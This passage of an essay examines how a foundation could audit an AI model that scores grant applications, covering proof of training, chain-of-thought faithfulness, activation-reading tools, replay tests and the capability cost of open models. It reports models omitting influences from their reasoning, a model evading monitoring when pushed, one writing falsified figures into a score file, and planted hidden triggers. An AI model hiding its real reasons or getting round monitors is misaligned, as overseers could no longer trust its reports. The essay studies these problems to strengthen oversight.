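Such a certificate could expose undeclared data or a substituted training program, but it wouldn't show that the declared data were harmless. Aguirre and Millet list detecting poisoned data and models as an unsolved problem. As of July 2024, the prototype covered only fine-tuning, and no third party had audited it.

A proof of training can protect against the faults that Goldwasser and colleagues describe only if it also covers the random numbers. They suggest that the client could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove it had drawn them properly, or several parties could generate them together. The foundation might use a public draw like the one proposed for its scoring seeds. Goldwasser and colleagues add that verified training works best when the client specifies the training method and the contractor only provides the computing power. If the contractor also designs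 the method, a proof that it followed its own design is much less reassuring.

A foundation that fine-tuned an OLMo model on its own past decisions would need a certificate only for the fine-tuning, in addition to Ai2's published material. The certificate would show applicants which set of decisions the model was fine-tuned on, if an auditor could see the files behind the hash. AICert could not yet issue such a certificate in 2024, because it accepted only training data that was publicly available online, and a funder's past decisions are usually confidential.

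## Does a model's written reasoning show why it decided?

Inspection and proof of training concern what the foundation's model tends to do, but the marine biologist wants to know why it gave her project a 2 for feasibility. The reason given in the report is a missing sample-size calculation. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reports the considerations that actually produced the answer.

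The foundation can sign the reasoning together with the score. The signature then proves that the model wrote both, but not that one caused the other. A language model computes each token from all the text before it. Leaving the random seed aside,

*r* = *g*(*x*) and *s* = *f*(*x*, *r*)

where *x* is the application with its instructions, *r* the reasoning and *s* the score. The university's name is part of *x*, so it can lower *s* directly without appearing in *r*. The signed record contains *x*, *r* and *s*, and would be equally valid whether the missing calculation or the name produced the 2. If the model writes the score first and the reasons afterwards, those reasons cannot have caused the score at all, so the foundation's instructions should put the reasons first.

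*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful. No single test catches all three. The model may produce a plausible justification for an answer that was already fixed, which researchers look for by planting a cue and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, although the words don't describe that computation. Researchers look for this by altering the reasoning. Or the choice and order of the words may carry information that a human reader cannot see, which researchers look for by paraphrasing the reasoning to see whether performance drops.

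### Do models admit to using a hint?

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six types of hint, each pointing to a particular answer, in multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the detail in an explanation isn't evidence that it is honest.

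Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion or an answer key obtained without authorisation. The five hints given as added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Of the two fully open OLMo models, the larger reached 81.0% and the smaller 56.9%, but size explained little of the variation across all 12 models.

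How often models acknowledged a hint depended on its type. They acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9% and a claim about their own earlier answer in 35.5%. Young did not test the names of applicants' institutions as hints. A famous university's name seems more like the professor's opinion than the stolen key, so written reasoning may often omit its influence.

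These percentages are rough. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The results also depend on the judging method. A second method, which searched for keywords before consulting a panel of models, put acknowledgement of the professor's opinion at 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the first. Young ran each version of a question only once, so some changes of answer may have been due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating single runs as definitive evidence of faithfulness, since both answers and explanations can vary between runs on the same input.

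Young also compared the written reasoning with the final answer users see. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A keyword can appear without an admission that the hint mattered, but the gap is large enough that the foundation should put both the full reasoning and the finished report in its attested record. The foundation has the full reasoning if it uses an open-weight model. Davies and Bearman note that developers of closed models have reasons to withhold it, including the risk that competitors will train on it.

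### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

Faithfulness is a stricter standard than a body needs if it only wants to catch forbidden reasons. Such a body can rely on monitorability, the extent to which a human or automated reader can detect a model's misconduct from what it writes. Reasoning that omits much can still be monitorable if it usually mentions the forbidden considerations.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it had more control over what that reasoning contained. It sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI pushed it to. The company says its findings come largely from tests of this kind, and it found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

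OpenAI also tested Astra without any incentive to evade, according to the system card (the developer's safety report) quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In another passage, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reports that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

Other developers report mixed results. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, though its automated audits found unfaithful reasoning less often in more powerful models. None of the three companies publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

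A funder that switches to a newer model may therefore get better scores but less informative reasons. It would have to repeat the hint tests on every version it approves, preferably with hints that resemble the influences it worries about, such as a reviewer's supposed opinion of the applicant.

### The case for taking the reasoning seriously

Some researchers hold that written reasoning is informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without it. Most language models pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many sequential steps of a calculation they can do before writing the next one. A model can get past this limit by writing down an intermediate result and using it as input for later tokens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes both the limit and this workaround in Claude. If a decision depends on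 a long calculation, some of the calculation has to go through the written text, where an auditor may be able to follow it.

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitors when written reasoning is necessary. OpenAI's findings on Astra point the same way, since the company suspects the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that models trained to reason at length are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influenced them.

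In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) accept that a hard task may require written reasoning but point out that the text may still omit some of what the model uses. The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can do without it "is greatly expanded". Press reports attribute this to a "looped" design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed those reports. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

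Grant scoring probably includes some judgments that take several steps of reasoning, such as working out whether 12 seagrass plots are enough to detect a 20% difference in survival, and others that may take none, such as a general impression that a plan looks weak. The foundation could test how much the written reasoning affects scores by rescoring old applications with the reasoning switched off. If the scores hardly change, the model didn't need the reasoning to produce them, so the reasoning is weaker evidence of why the model gave those scores.

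An auditor with access to the model's weights can test whether a single sentence in the filed reasoning affected the score. For example, they can change "the plan lacks a sample-size calculation" to say that the plan has one, revise any later sentences that depend on it, and let the model continue to the score. If the model still tends to give a 2, that sentence probably didn't produce the score.

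Explanations can also be useful without being complete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models for decisions such as whether a patient had heart disease, together with an explanation. Other models then predicted each model's decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

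*G* = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

Here *a*₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *a*₁ the share with it. If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, *G* would be 20%. Across the 18 models, *G* ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by another model that had reached the same decision helped less, even if that model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own decision contains some information about itself that other models lack. The conclusions held when Mayne and colleagues used the model's written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users.

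Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all the predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. An appeal board with only the first transcript would see a coherent principle but not that the model failed to apply it in the second case.

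### Replay with one fact changed

The GPT-5.2 case shows how to test a stated reason by changing one fact, running the model again and seeing whether the decision changes. This can show what the score depends on, which rerunning the model on the same facts cannot.

One run with a change is not enough to show that the change affected the score. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two runs on the same file will differ by at least one point about one time in six. The appeal board should run each version many times with different random seeds. It should also test a harmless change for comparison, since any edit might shift the score a little.

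In this invented example, the board runs five versions of the biologist's application 40 times each:

| Version of the application | Average feasibility score |
|---|---|
| As the model received it, without the appendix | 2.4 |
| Another little-known university | 2.4 |
| A famous university | 3.0 |
| Sample-size calculation restored | 3.3 |
| Famous university and calculation restored | 3.4 |

With a standard deviation of 0.5, chance alone would rarely make two of these averages differ by more than about 0.2 points. The missing calculation did lower the score, as stated in the report. The university's name also affected the score, mainly when the calculation was missing. In those cases, the model deducted less for the omission if the applicant came from a famous university. The stated reason was real but incomplete, and a reader could not have established that from the transcript alone.

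The last row matters because a test that changes only one fact at a time can miss such combinations. Mayne and colleagues make this criticism of earlier faithfulness tests, and they used similar real cases that differed in up to two features. Realistic edits are also hard to make. To change the university, the board also has to change its address, the description of its laboratories and the applicant's email domain, or the file will contradict itself. The board should leave the original instructions unchanged. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites evidence that asking a model for an explanation can make its predictions worse, so adding "state whether the university mattered" would mean testing a different procedure.

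The foundation needs many applications to learn whether the model has a general bias. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such biases and tested seven models on decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. A model read some of the applications, but none of the decisions, and suggested facts that might affect the decisions. The system then produced two versions of each application, one with the fact made prominent and one with it removed. It reported a bias if the fact shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

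In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a sentence about religious affiliation changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision from rejection to approval. In the rejection, the model called the applicant's debt-to-income ratio a serious obstacle, and in the approval it said good credit outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either response. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The search also found new biases, including one for formal writing. But many of the effects are small and uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval included zero for a third of the reported biases.

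Suppose the foundation tests 1,000 old applications, each under the name of a little-known university and a famous one. The numbers are again invented. In 60 cases, the two versions get different results: only the famous-name version passes the funding threshold in 45, and only the other version passes in 15. The famous name therefore has a net advantage of 3 percentage points. If the name had no effect, the 60 cases would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. But some of the 45 differences are probably due to random variation between runs, and the test doesn't show which ones. An applicant who wants to know whether she lost the grant because of her university's name still needs repeated runs of her own application.

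Anyone can try this on a closed model while its developer still offers the same version. With an open-weight model, the board can still do it two years later, using the weights named in the record.

### Reading the model's internal representations

A replay tests only the facts that somebody thinks to change. An inspector with access to the model's weights can also look for unstated considerations in its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a technique that turns activations into a list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them.

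The researchers call the technique the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's final layer, at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This gives one table of numbers per layer, *J*, which they apply to the activations *h*:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

The model's own output table *W* converts the result into a rating for every token in its vocabulary, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the ratings into probabilities. The inspector reads the most probable tokens. Once someone has computed *J*, each reading takes little computation.

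Anthropic's experiments show that the words the lens finds can correspond to steps in the model's reasoning. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8 without writing "spider", but the lens finds that word partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In a pre-release test, the lens showed "manipulation" while Claude Opus 4.6 was writing falsified figures into a score file. The researchers also found traces of hidden objectives that colleagues had planted in other models.

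In the experiment closest to a review body's problem, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply themselves, selecting the option it normally rejected. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that option. The lens gave a strong reading for the word "BUT", and this reading was much weaker when the forced choice matched the model's preference. A reader with only the text would have seen an ordinary argument for a choice that the model hadn't made.

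If the biologist's appeal board can repeat her run exactly, it can compute the activations afterwards, so the foundation wouldn't need to store them. Using the lens, the board might find "prestige" or "unknown" at the point where the model wrote the 2. As with other tools that read activations, that would not prove that her university's name lowered the score. The reading is a list of unconnected words, so "unknown" could refer to the university, the survival rate of the seagrass or something else. The lens also names only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it can't name most universities. Some of its readings make no sense even to the researchers.

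If the lens showed nothing, that would prove even less. When Anthropic deleted this set of representations from Claude, the model could no longer reason in several steps, but it still wrote fluently, classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. A well-practised association between small universities and weak proposals might also work automatically and never show up in the lens. The paper does not claim that monitoring these representations is enough to detect misaligned behaviour.

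For now, the lens is more useful for finding leads than for deciding appeals. If "prestige" appears in a reading, the board can change the university's name and run the file again to see whether the score changes. Before the board could treat a reading as evidence in its own right, someone would have to measure how often the lens misses a consideration that changed a grant score and how often it shows one that made no difference. Outside auditors cannot apply the lens to Claude on their own, but Anthropic has released the lens's code and a demonstration on open-weight models. Anthropic also reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

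### What a debate adds to the record

A review body could also have several models argue about a case before one of them scores it. In the seagrass case, one model might argue for funding and another against, while a third reads the exchange and gives the score. The foundation would sign each contribution and link it to the one before.

The record would then contain objections and replies people can check against the application. If the opposing model's objection was a missing sample-size calculation, the supporting model's reply could cite the appendix with the calculation, unless the software had dropped that appendix from both models' copies. The order of the signed contributions would also show which arguments the scoring model had received before it gave the score. An appeal board could quickly see whether anyone had answered a decisive objection.

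The debate would not show which argument produced the score. The scoring model receives the application as well as the transcript, so the university's name can affect the score directly, as it can when a single model writes its own reasons. The debaters' arguments are not evidence of their own assessments either, because each must argue its assigned side. The forced-choice experiment shows how readily a model will argue for an option it normally rejects. Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so three copies could agree on a biased score without any mentioning the university. Models from different developers might share fewer, but the foundation would have to test that.

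The board can replay a debate too. It could remove the exchange about sample size, run the scoring model 40 times on the shortened transcript and compare the average score with the full transcript's. If the average stayed at 2.4, the exchange probably contributed little to the score, even if it filled much of the transcript.

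## How much capability does a panel give up for an inspectable model?

Auditors need a model's weights to rerun a case on their own machines, read the model's activations or replay an appeal two years later. The developers of the strongest models keep the weights secret, so a foundation that wants these checks has to accept a weaker model. How much weaker depends on whether the foundation settles for open weights, also requires published training data, or wants a model whose inner workings people can read.

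### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers often express the gap as the time since a closed model first did as well as today's best open-weight one. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put the average delay since January at four months. On its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the average gap was 8 points. For example, of two models released in April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, though the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

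*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer and slightly lower estimate, using a different index to compare the leading models on 3 December. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The delay was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a public body that ruled out Chinese models would accept a delay of about six months. Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

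How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones varies with the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on hacking tasks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber tasks, and one of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

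The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run tests that are closer to a grant panel's work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to GPT-5.2's, a model six months older. On graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GLM-5.2 got 91.4% right, against 90.9–95.5% for three closed American models. On harder science problems it got 74.5%, against 79–83%. The gap was much wider for rewriting whole programs in another programming language, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and the closed models scored 60.7–80.1%.

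CAISI keeps the programming test private, but the science questions are public and may have leaked into training data, so some of the apparent equality on science could come from memorized answers. The programming test is also a longer task, in which an early mistake can spoil the rest. A grant review falls between the two, since the model has to answer scientific questions about a long file but doesn't have to build anything.

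A single index score is a poor guide for a panel. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models scored 54 on the testing company's Intelligence Index in April 2026, six points behind GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions of the index, so the two scores aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also gives a quarter of the total weight to coding, which a grant panel has little use for.

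A delay of three or four months may make little difference to a funder. It has to choose its model before the call opens, test it on old applications and keep it unchanged until the last decision, so any model it chooses will be several months old by then.

### Published training data

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives up to 6 points for how freely people can use a model and up to 12 for how much its developer discloses about training. A model with downloadable weights and secret training data can therefore get full marks for availability but few for transparency. The difference matters to the foundation if it wants to search the training data.

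The capability lost in this step is harder to express in months. The Allen Institute for AI reported in November 2025 that the largest OLMo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, performed nearly as well as Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model of the same size, after training on about a sixth as much text. But Qwen3-32B was already seven months old and had never been among the strongest models. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, has about 20 times as many weights.

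Much of the capability gap between fully open models and the best open-weight ones comes from differences in funding. Publishing the training data doesn't make a finished model worse, and a company with a large budget could publish a fully open model close to the best open-weight ones. It would have to leave out training texts that it is allowed to use but not republish, and competitors could copy its methods. For now, a foundation that insists on a fully open model mostly has to choose among smaller ones.

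### Models that people can read

Even with all of OLMo's files, an inspector can't directly see why the model gave a 2. Some researchers therefore try to build models whose parts have meanings people can understand.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published by OpenAI researchers in November 2025, describes one approach. In an ordinary language model, each unit influences thousands of others. The researchers trained small models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each unit had only a few connections. They then removed every part that a given task didn't need and examined what was left. One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The remaining circuit was small enough to follow by hand. One part detected a quotation mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a third copied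 that information to the end of the text.

The researchers estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, and they had not managed to keep larger models readable. Matching quotation marks is also far simpler than judging whether a sampling plan is adequate.

The start-up Guide Labs took a different approach with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-weight model released in February 2026. Much of the information behind each predicted word passes through a layer of concepts, many of which have human-readable names, and users can turn individual concepts up or down. The company claims the model has about 90% of the ability of comparable models. That is a much smaller loss of capability than OpenAI's, but the comparison is with other small models, and a list of active concepts explains less than a complete circuit.

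### How well an open-weight model reviews papers

General test scores show only indirectly how well a model would do on a panel. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1,963 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. The system's accept-or-reject choices matched the conference's decisions in 81.8% of cases, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer and 92.4% for the top 1% of reviewers.

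The 81.8% came from a panel of AI reviewers. Sahu and colleagues gave the model different roles, such as a theorist focused on formal rigour and an empiricist focused on experiments. Another copy of the model then checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and combined their reports into a decision. The better single reviewers reached about 70%, and a simple majority vote among all the roles reached 75.1%.

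These percentages are hard to apply to a real panel because of how the papers were sampled. Sahu and colleagues included every paper that the conference had selected for a talk or a spotlight, but only 300 of the 3,115 it had accepted as ordinary posters. Highly rated papers therefore made up two thirds of the accepted papers in the test, compared with 16% at the conference, so the test probably contained fewer borderline acceptances. A program that rejected everything would have scored 54.5%. On the other hand, the comparison favours the humans, because the conference's decision-makers had read those same human reviews before deciding.

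The model, gpt-oss-120b, is also old. It scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, nearly 11 points below Kimi K2.6, so open-weight models have improved since that experiment by more than the 8 points that separate them from closed models.

Price also matters if panels of AI reviewers work much better than single reviewers. In AISI's hacking tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A foundation could spend the savings on more reviews of each application, although running a model on rented attested hardware would cost more than these prices.

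Letting applicants reply to reviewers can make the reviewers less accurate. In *ReviewerToo*, another AI agent wrote a reply on the authors' behalf, and accuracy fell when the reviewers could revise their verdicts. On a 100-point measure that combines two types of error, the theorist reviewer's score fell from 71.9 to 63.6 and the empiricist's from 70.7 to 60.4, mainly because they accepted more papers that the conference had rejected. Sahu and colleagues suspect that a confident reply changes the model's verdict too easily. If the biologist's foundation let an AI reviewer reconsider after an appeal, the foundation might reward persuasive writing.

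### What agreement with past decisions fails to measure

A model can match a panel's decisions and still be a bad reviewer, because those decisions are partly luck. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which separate committees judged the same papers. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, they disagree on about a quarter of all papers and agree on about 75%. A model that matched one committee more than 75% of the time might have learned that committee's habits rather than recognised better science.

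Some of those habits may be unfair. If the foundation's past panels marked down little-known universities, a model with the same prejudice would match their decisions better than an unbiased one. Measuring agreement also leaves out the reasons for each decision. Two reviewers can both reject the seagrass project, one because they think it lacks a calculation that is in the appendix, and the other because the planting method is flawed.

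Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct less often than that reviewer's (86.2% against 92.3%). It did better overall because its correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

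The scientists' comments explain many of the errors. According to 37 of them, the AI reviewer had claimed that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, criticised a study of air pollution for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, although the paper included an equation and several lines of text on the correction. The claim that the biologist's sample-size calculation was missing could be the same type of mistake, even if the foundation's software had passed on her whole appendix. According to another 54 comments, the AI reviewer had objected to normal practice in a field, such as a particle physics paper not publishing data that the collaboration keeps internal.

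Kim and colleagues then built a benchmark from these ratings to compare newer models. Its score combines how many of a model's criticisms meet all three standards with how many of the good human criticisms the model also raises. AI judges replace the scientists and agree with them about as often as the scientists agree with each other. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 50.9. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, came third with 48.5. Kimi K2.6, also open-weight, scored 41.5, about the same as GPT-5.4 at 41.4.

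On this test, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by only 2.4 points. Changing the instructions made a much bigger difference. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 raise up to 15 criticisms instead of five, its score rose from 41.4 to 58.6. A foundation could lose more capability by writing poor instructions for a closed model than by choosing a good open-weight one. The benchmark doesn't include a fully open model, and it measures written criticism of papers. The foundation would still have to test how well a model scores the foundation's files.

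### Is there really a trade-off?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without testing for one. She discussed COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. A short list of rules was about as accurate. It predicted a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant could check this prediction by hand and point out any offences the court had miscounted.

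Rudin also argues that such results are to be expected, because for many datasets a large number of quite different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Researchers who believe in the trade-off don't look for it. She adds that people who understand a model notice errors in its data sooner, so the interpretable model may end up more accurate in use.

Her argument is strongest for data that comes as a table of meaningful facts, such as ages and numbers of offences. A grant application is thousands of words of prose, and what matters in it varies by field. *ReviewerToo* contains a rough test of simple methods on such material. A program that combined many small decision rules based on word frequencies in a paper matched the conference's decision 63.7% of the time, against about 70% for the better single AI reviewers and 81.8% for the full AI panel.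 The program was probably not the best possible simple model, and with so many rules it wasn't especially readable. Still, the result suggests that large models have a real advantage in reviewing.

The reply from scale doesn't settle the choice between closed and open-weight models, however, because both are large language models and, in Rudin's terms, black boxes. The small gap on Kim and colleagues' benchmark supports her on this narrower question, so anyone who claims that a panel needs a closed model for written reviews should have to show it.

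### When inspection is worth the lost accuracy

How much accuracy a foundation should give up depends on how many faults inspection would prevent. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, a closed model makes 100 wrong rulings and an inspectable one makes 150. These numbers are invented, and the gap is deliberately large. The closed model gets 900 cases right and the inspectable one 850. Now suppose the closed model also has faults that nobody detects, which spoil a share *b* of the rulings it would otherwise get right. It loses its lead when

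900 × (1 − *b*) = 850

which gives *b* = 50/900, or about 5.6%. If the inspectable model made only 120 errors, the threshold would fall to 2.2%.

This assumes that the inspectable model has no such faults, which would be true only if inspectors found and removed them all. If both models start with equally damaging faults and inspection removes a share *d* of the damage in the inspectable one, the threshold becomes

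*b* = (0.90 − 0.85) / (0.90 − (1 − *d*) × 0.85)

With perfect inspection, *d* is 1 and the threshold is again 5.6%. If inspection removes half the damage, the faults would have to spoil 10.5% of otherwise correct rulings before the inspectable model became the better choice. If it removes only a quarter, the threshold rises to 19%. Trained inspectors have often failed to find planted behaviours, so a foundation shouldn't assume that *d* is close to 1.

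The calculation should also leave out faults that the foundation can catch without the weights:

| Fault | How to expose it | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor runs a cheaper model | Attestation | Yes, if the provider offers attested runs |
| Someone changes the approved instructions | Attestation | Yes, on the same condition |
| An official alters the score | The signature on the record | Yes, if the run is attested |
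| The model marks down little-known universities | The same files under different names | Yes, while the provider still offers that version |
| The model fails on a type of case that nobody thought to test | Activations, gradients or further training may give clues | Only if the developer gives inspectors this access |
| The model learned test questions in advance | A search of the training data | Only if the developer opens its data |
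| Someone planted a secret trigger during training | Possibly nothing | No reliable method |

Suppose faults spoil 7% of the closed model's 900 otherwise correct rulings, with 4 percentage points due to substituted models and altered instructions and 3 to a learned bias. Without attestation, the closed model gets 837 cases right, fewer than the 850 a fault-free inspectable model gets right. If attestation prevents the substitutions and alterations, the closed model gets 873 right, more than the inspectable model. The learned bias is then the only one of these faults that remains a reason to choose the inspectable model. At present, large providers don't offer attested runs, so a foundation that used one of their models would be exposed to all of these faults.

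A total error count doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on one group. A learned bias that makes 3% of the 900 otherwise correct rulings wrong affects 27 applicants. If a tenth of all applicants come from little-known universities and the bias affects only them, about 90 of those 900 rulings concern that group, and three in ten of these applicants would get the wrong result because of where they work. A public funder might reasonably accept 50 extra errors spread across all applicants to avoid that, but a committee that uses the model only to find mistakes in safety reports might not.

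The comparison also changes from year to year. As both types of model improve, the difference in their error rates may shrink, which would lower the threshold. The foundation should measure both error rates on its past applications before each round, with experts judging the criticisms as in Kim and colleagues' study.

### Using both kinds of model

A foundation can also split the work between two models. A closed model could list the strengths and weaknesses of the biologist's application, and an open-weight model could then score the application from that list. The appeal board could delete one of the listed weaknesses, rerun the scoring model and see whether the 2 became a 3. It would need nothing from the closed model's developer, because the list would be in the signed record.

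The closed model would still influence the result through what it lists. If it flagged weaknesses more readily in applications from little-known universities, the scoring model could apply the criteria perfectly and still reproduce the bias. The foundation can test for this by submitting the same application under two names and comparing the lists. It can also have the open-weight model score each application before and after seeing the list. The difference shows how far the list moved the score, and an auditor can check whether it lowered some groups' scores more than others'.

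The scoring model might also accept the list too readily, as the reviewers in *ReviewerToo* apparently did with the authors' replies. Requiring a quotation from the application for every weakness would expose some invented weaknesses. It wouldn't help with claims that something is missing, because there is no passage to quote. For those claims, the open-weight model should first search the full application for the item and record what it found.

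In another arrangement, both models rule independently and human reviewers decide the cases on which the models disagree. With the invented error rates of 10% and 15%, and yes-or-no rulings, the models would disagree in 220 of 1,000 cases and both be wrong in 15 if their errors were unrelated. If the reviewers resolved every disagreement correctly, errors would fall from the 100 that the more accurate model would make alone to 15.

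The errors of different AI models are probably correlated. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and found that about 21% of pairs from two AI models made the same point, versus about 3% of pairs from two humans. If the two models shared 70 of their errors, they would disagree in only 110 cases. People would have less to read, but 70 wrong rulings would go through because both models agreed on them. The arrangement would still be better than using either model alone, but by much less than the first calculation suggests. The foundation could estimate the overlap by having experts check a random sample of cases on which the models agreed.

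Rudin's rule lists suggest another way to divide the work. A language model could answer a fixed set of factual questions about each application, such as whether it contains a sample-size calculation, whether the budget covers the boats and whether the team has the permits it needs. A published formula would then turn the answers into a score. The biologist could see at once that she lost a point because the model answered "no" to the first question, and correct the answer by citing the page. The model could be open or closed, because anyone with the file can check its answers.

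This method suits feasibility much better than originality, because feasibility depends largely on whether an applicant has provided certain things. Sahu and colleagues found AI reviewers strong at checking facts and covering the literature but weak at assessing new methods and theoretical contributions, and nobody has a formula for assessing those either. The foundation could use the checklist for feasibility and budget and leave the originality score to its human members.

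## How could parties that distrust each other rely on one model?

A rerun or an attestation lets a foundation convince outsiders who have nothing to hide from it, but sometimes both sides have secrets. Suppose an association of small universities suspects that the foundation's model gives their applicants unfairly low scores. The association has written 500 test applications but won't share them, because the foundation could train the model to pass the test. The foundation keeps the model private because applicants would tailor their applications to it.

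Or suppose a funder in a neighbouring country wants to know whether the marine biologist has asked both funders to pay for the same seagrass project. Neither funder may show the other a confidential file. A model could settle both questions if it ran on a machine that neither side could spy on or tamper with.

### A secret model and a secret test

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution to the association's problem. The design, from the University of Cambridge, has three procedures that run inside TEEs.

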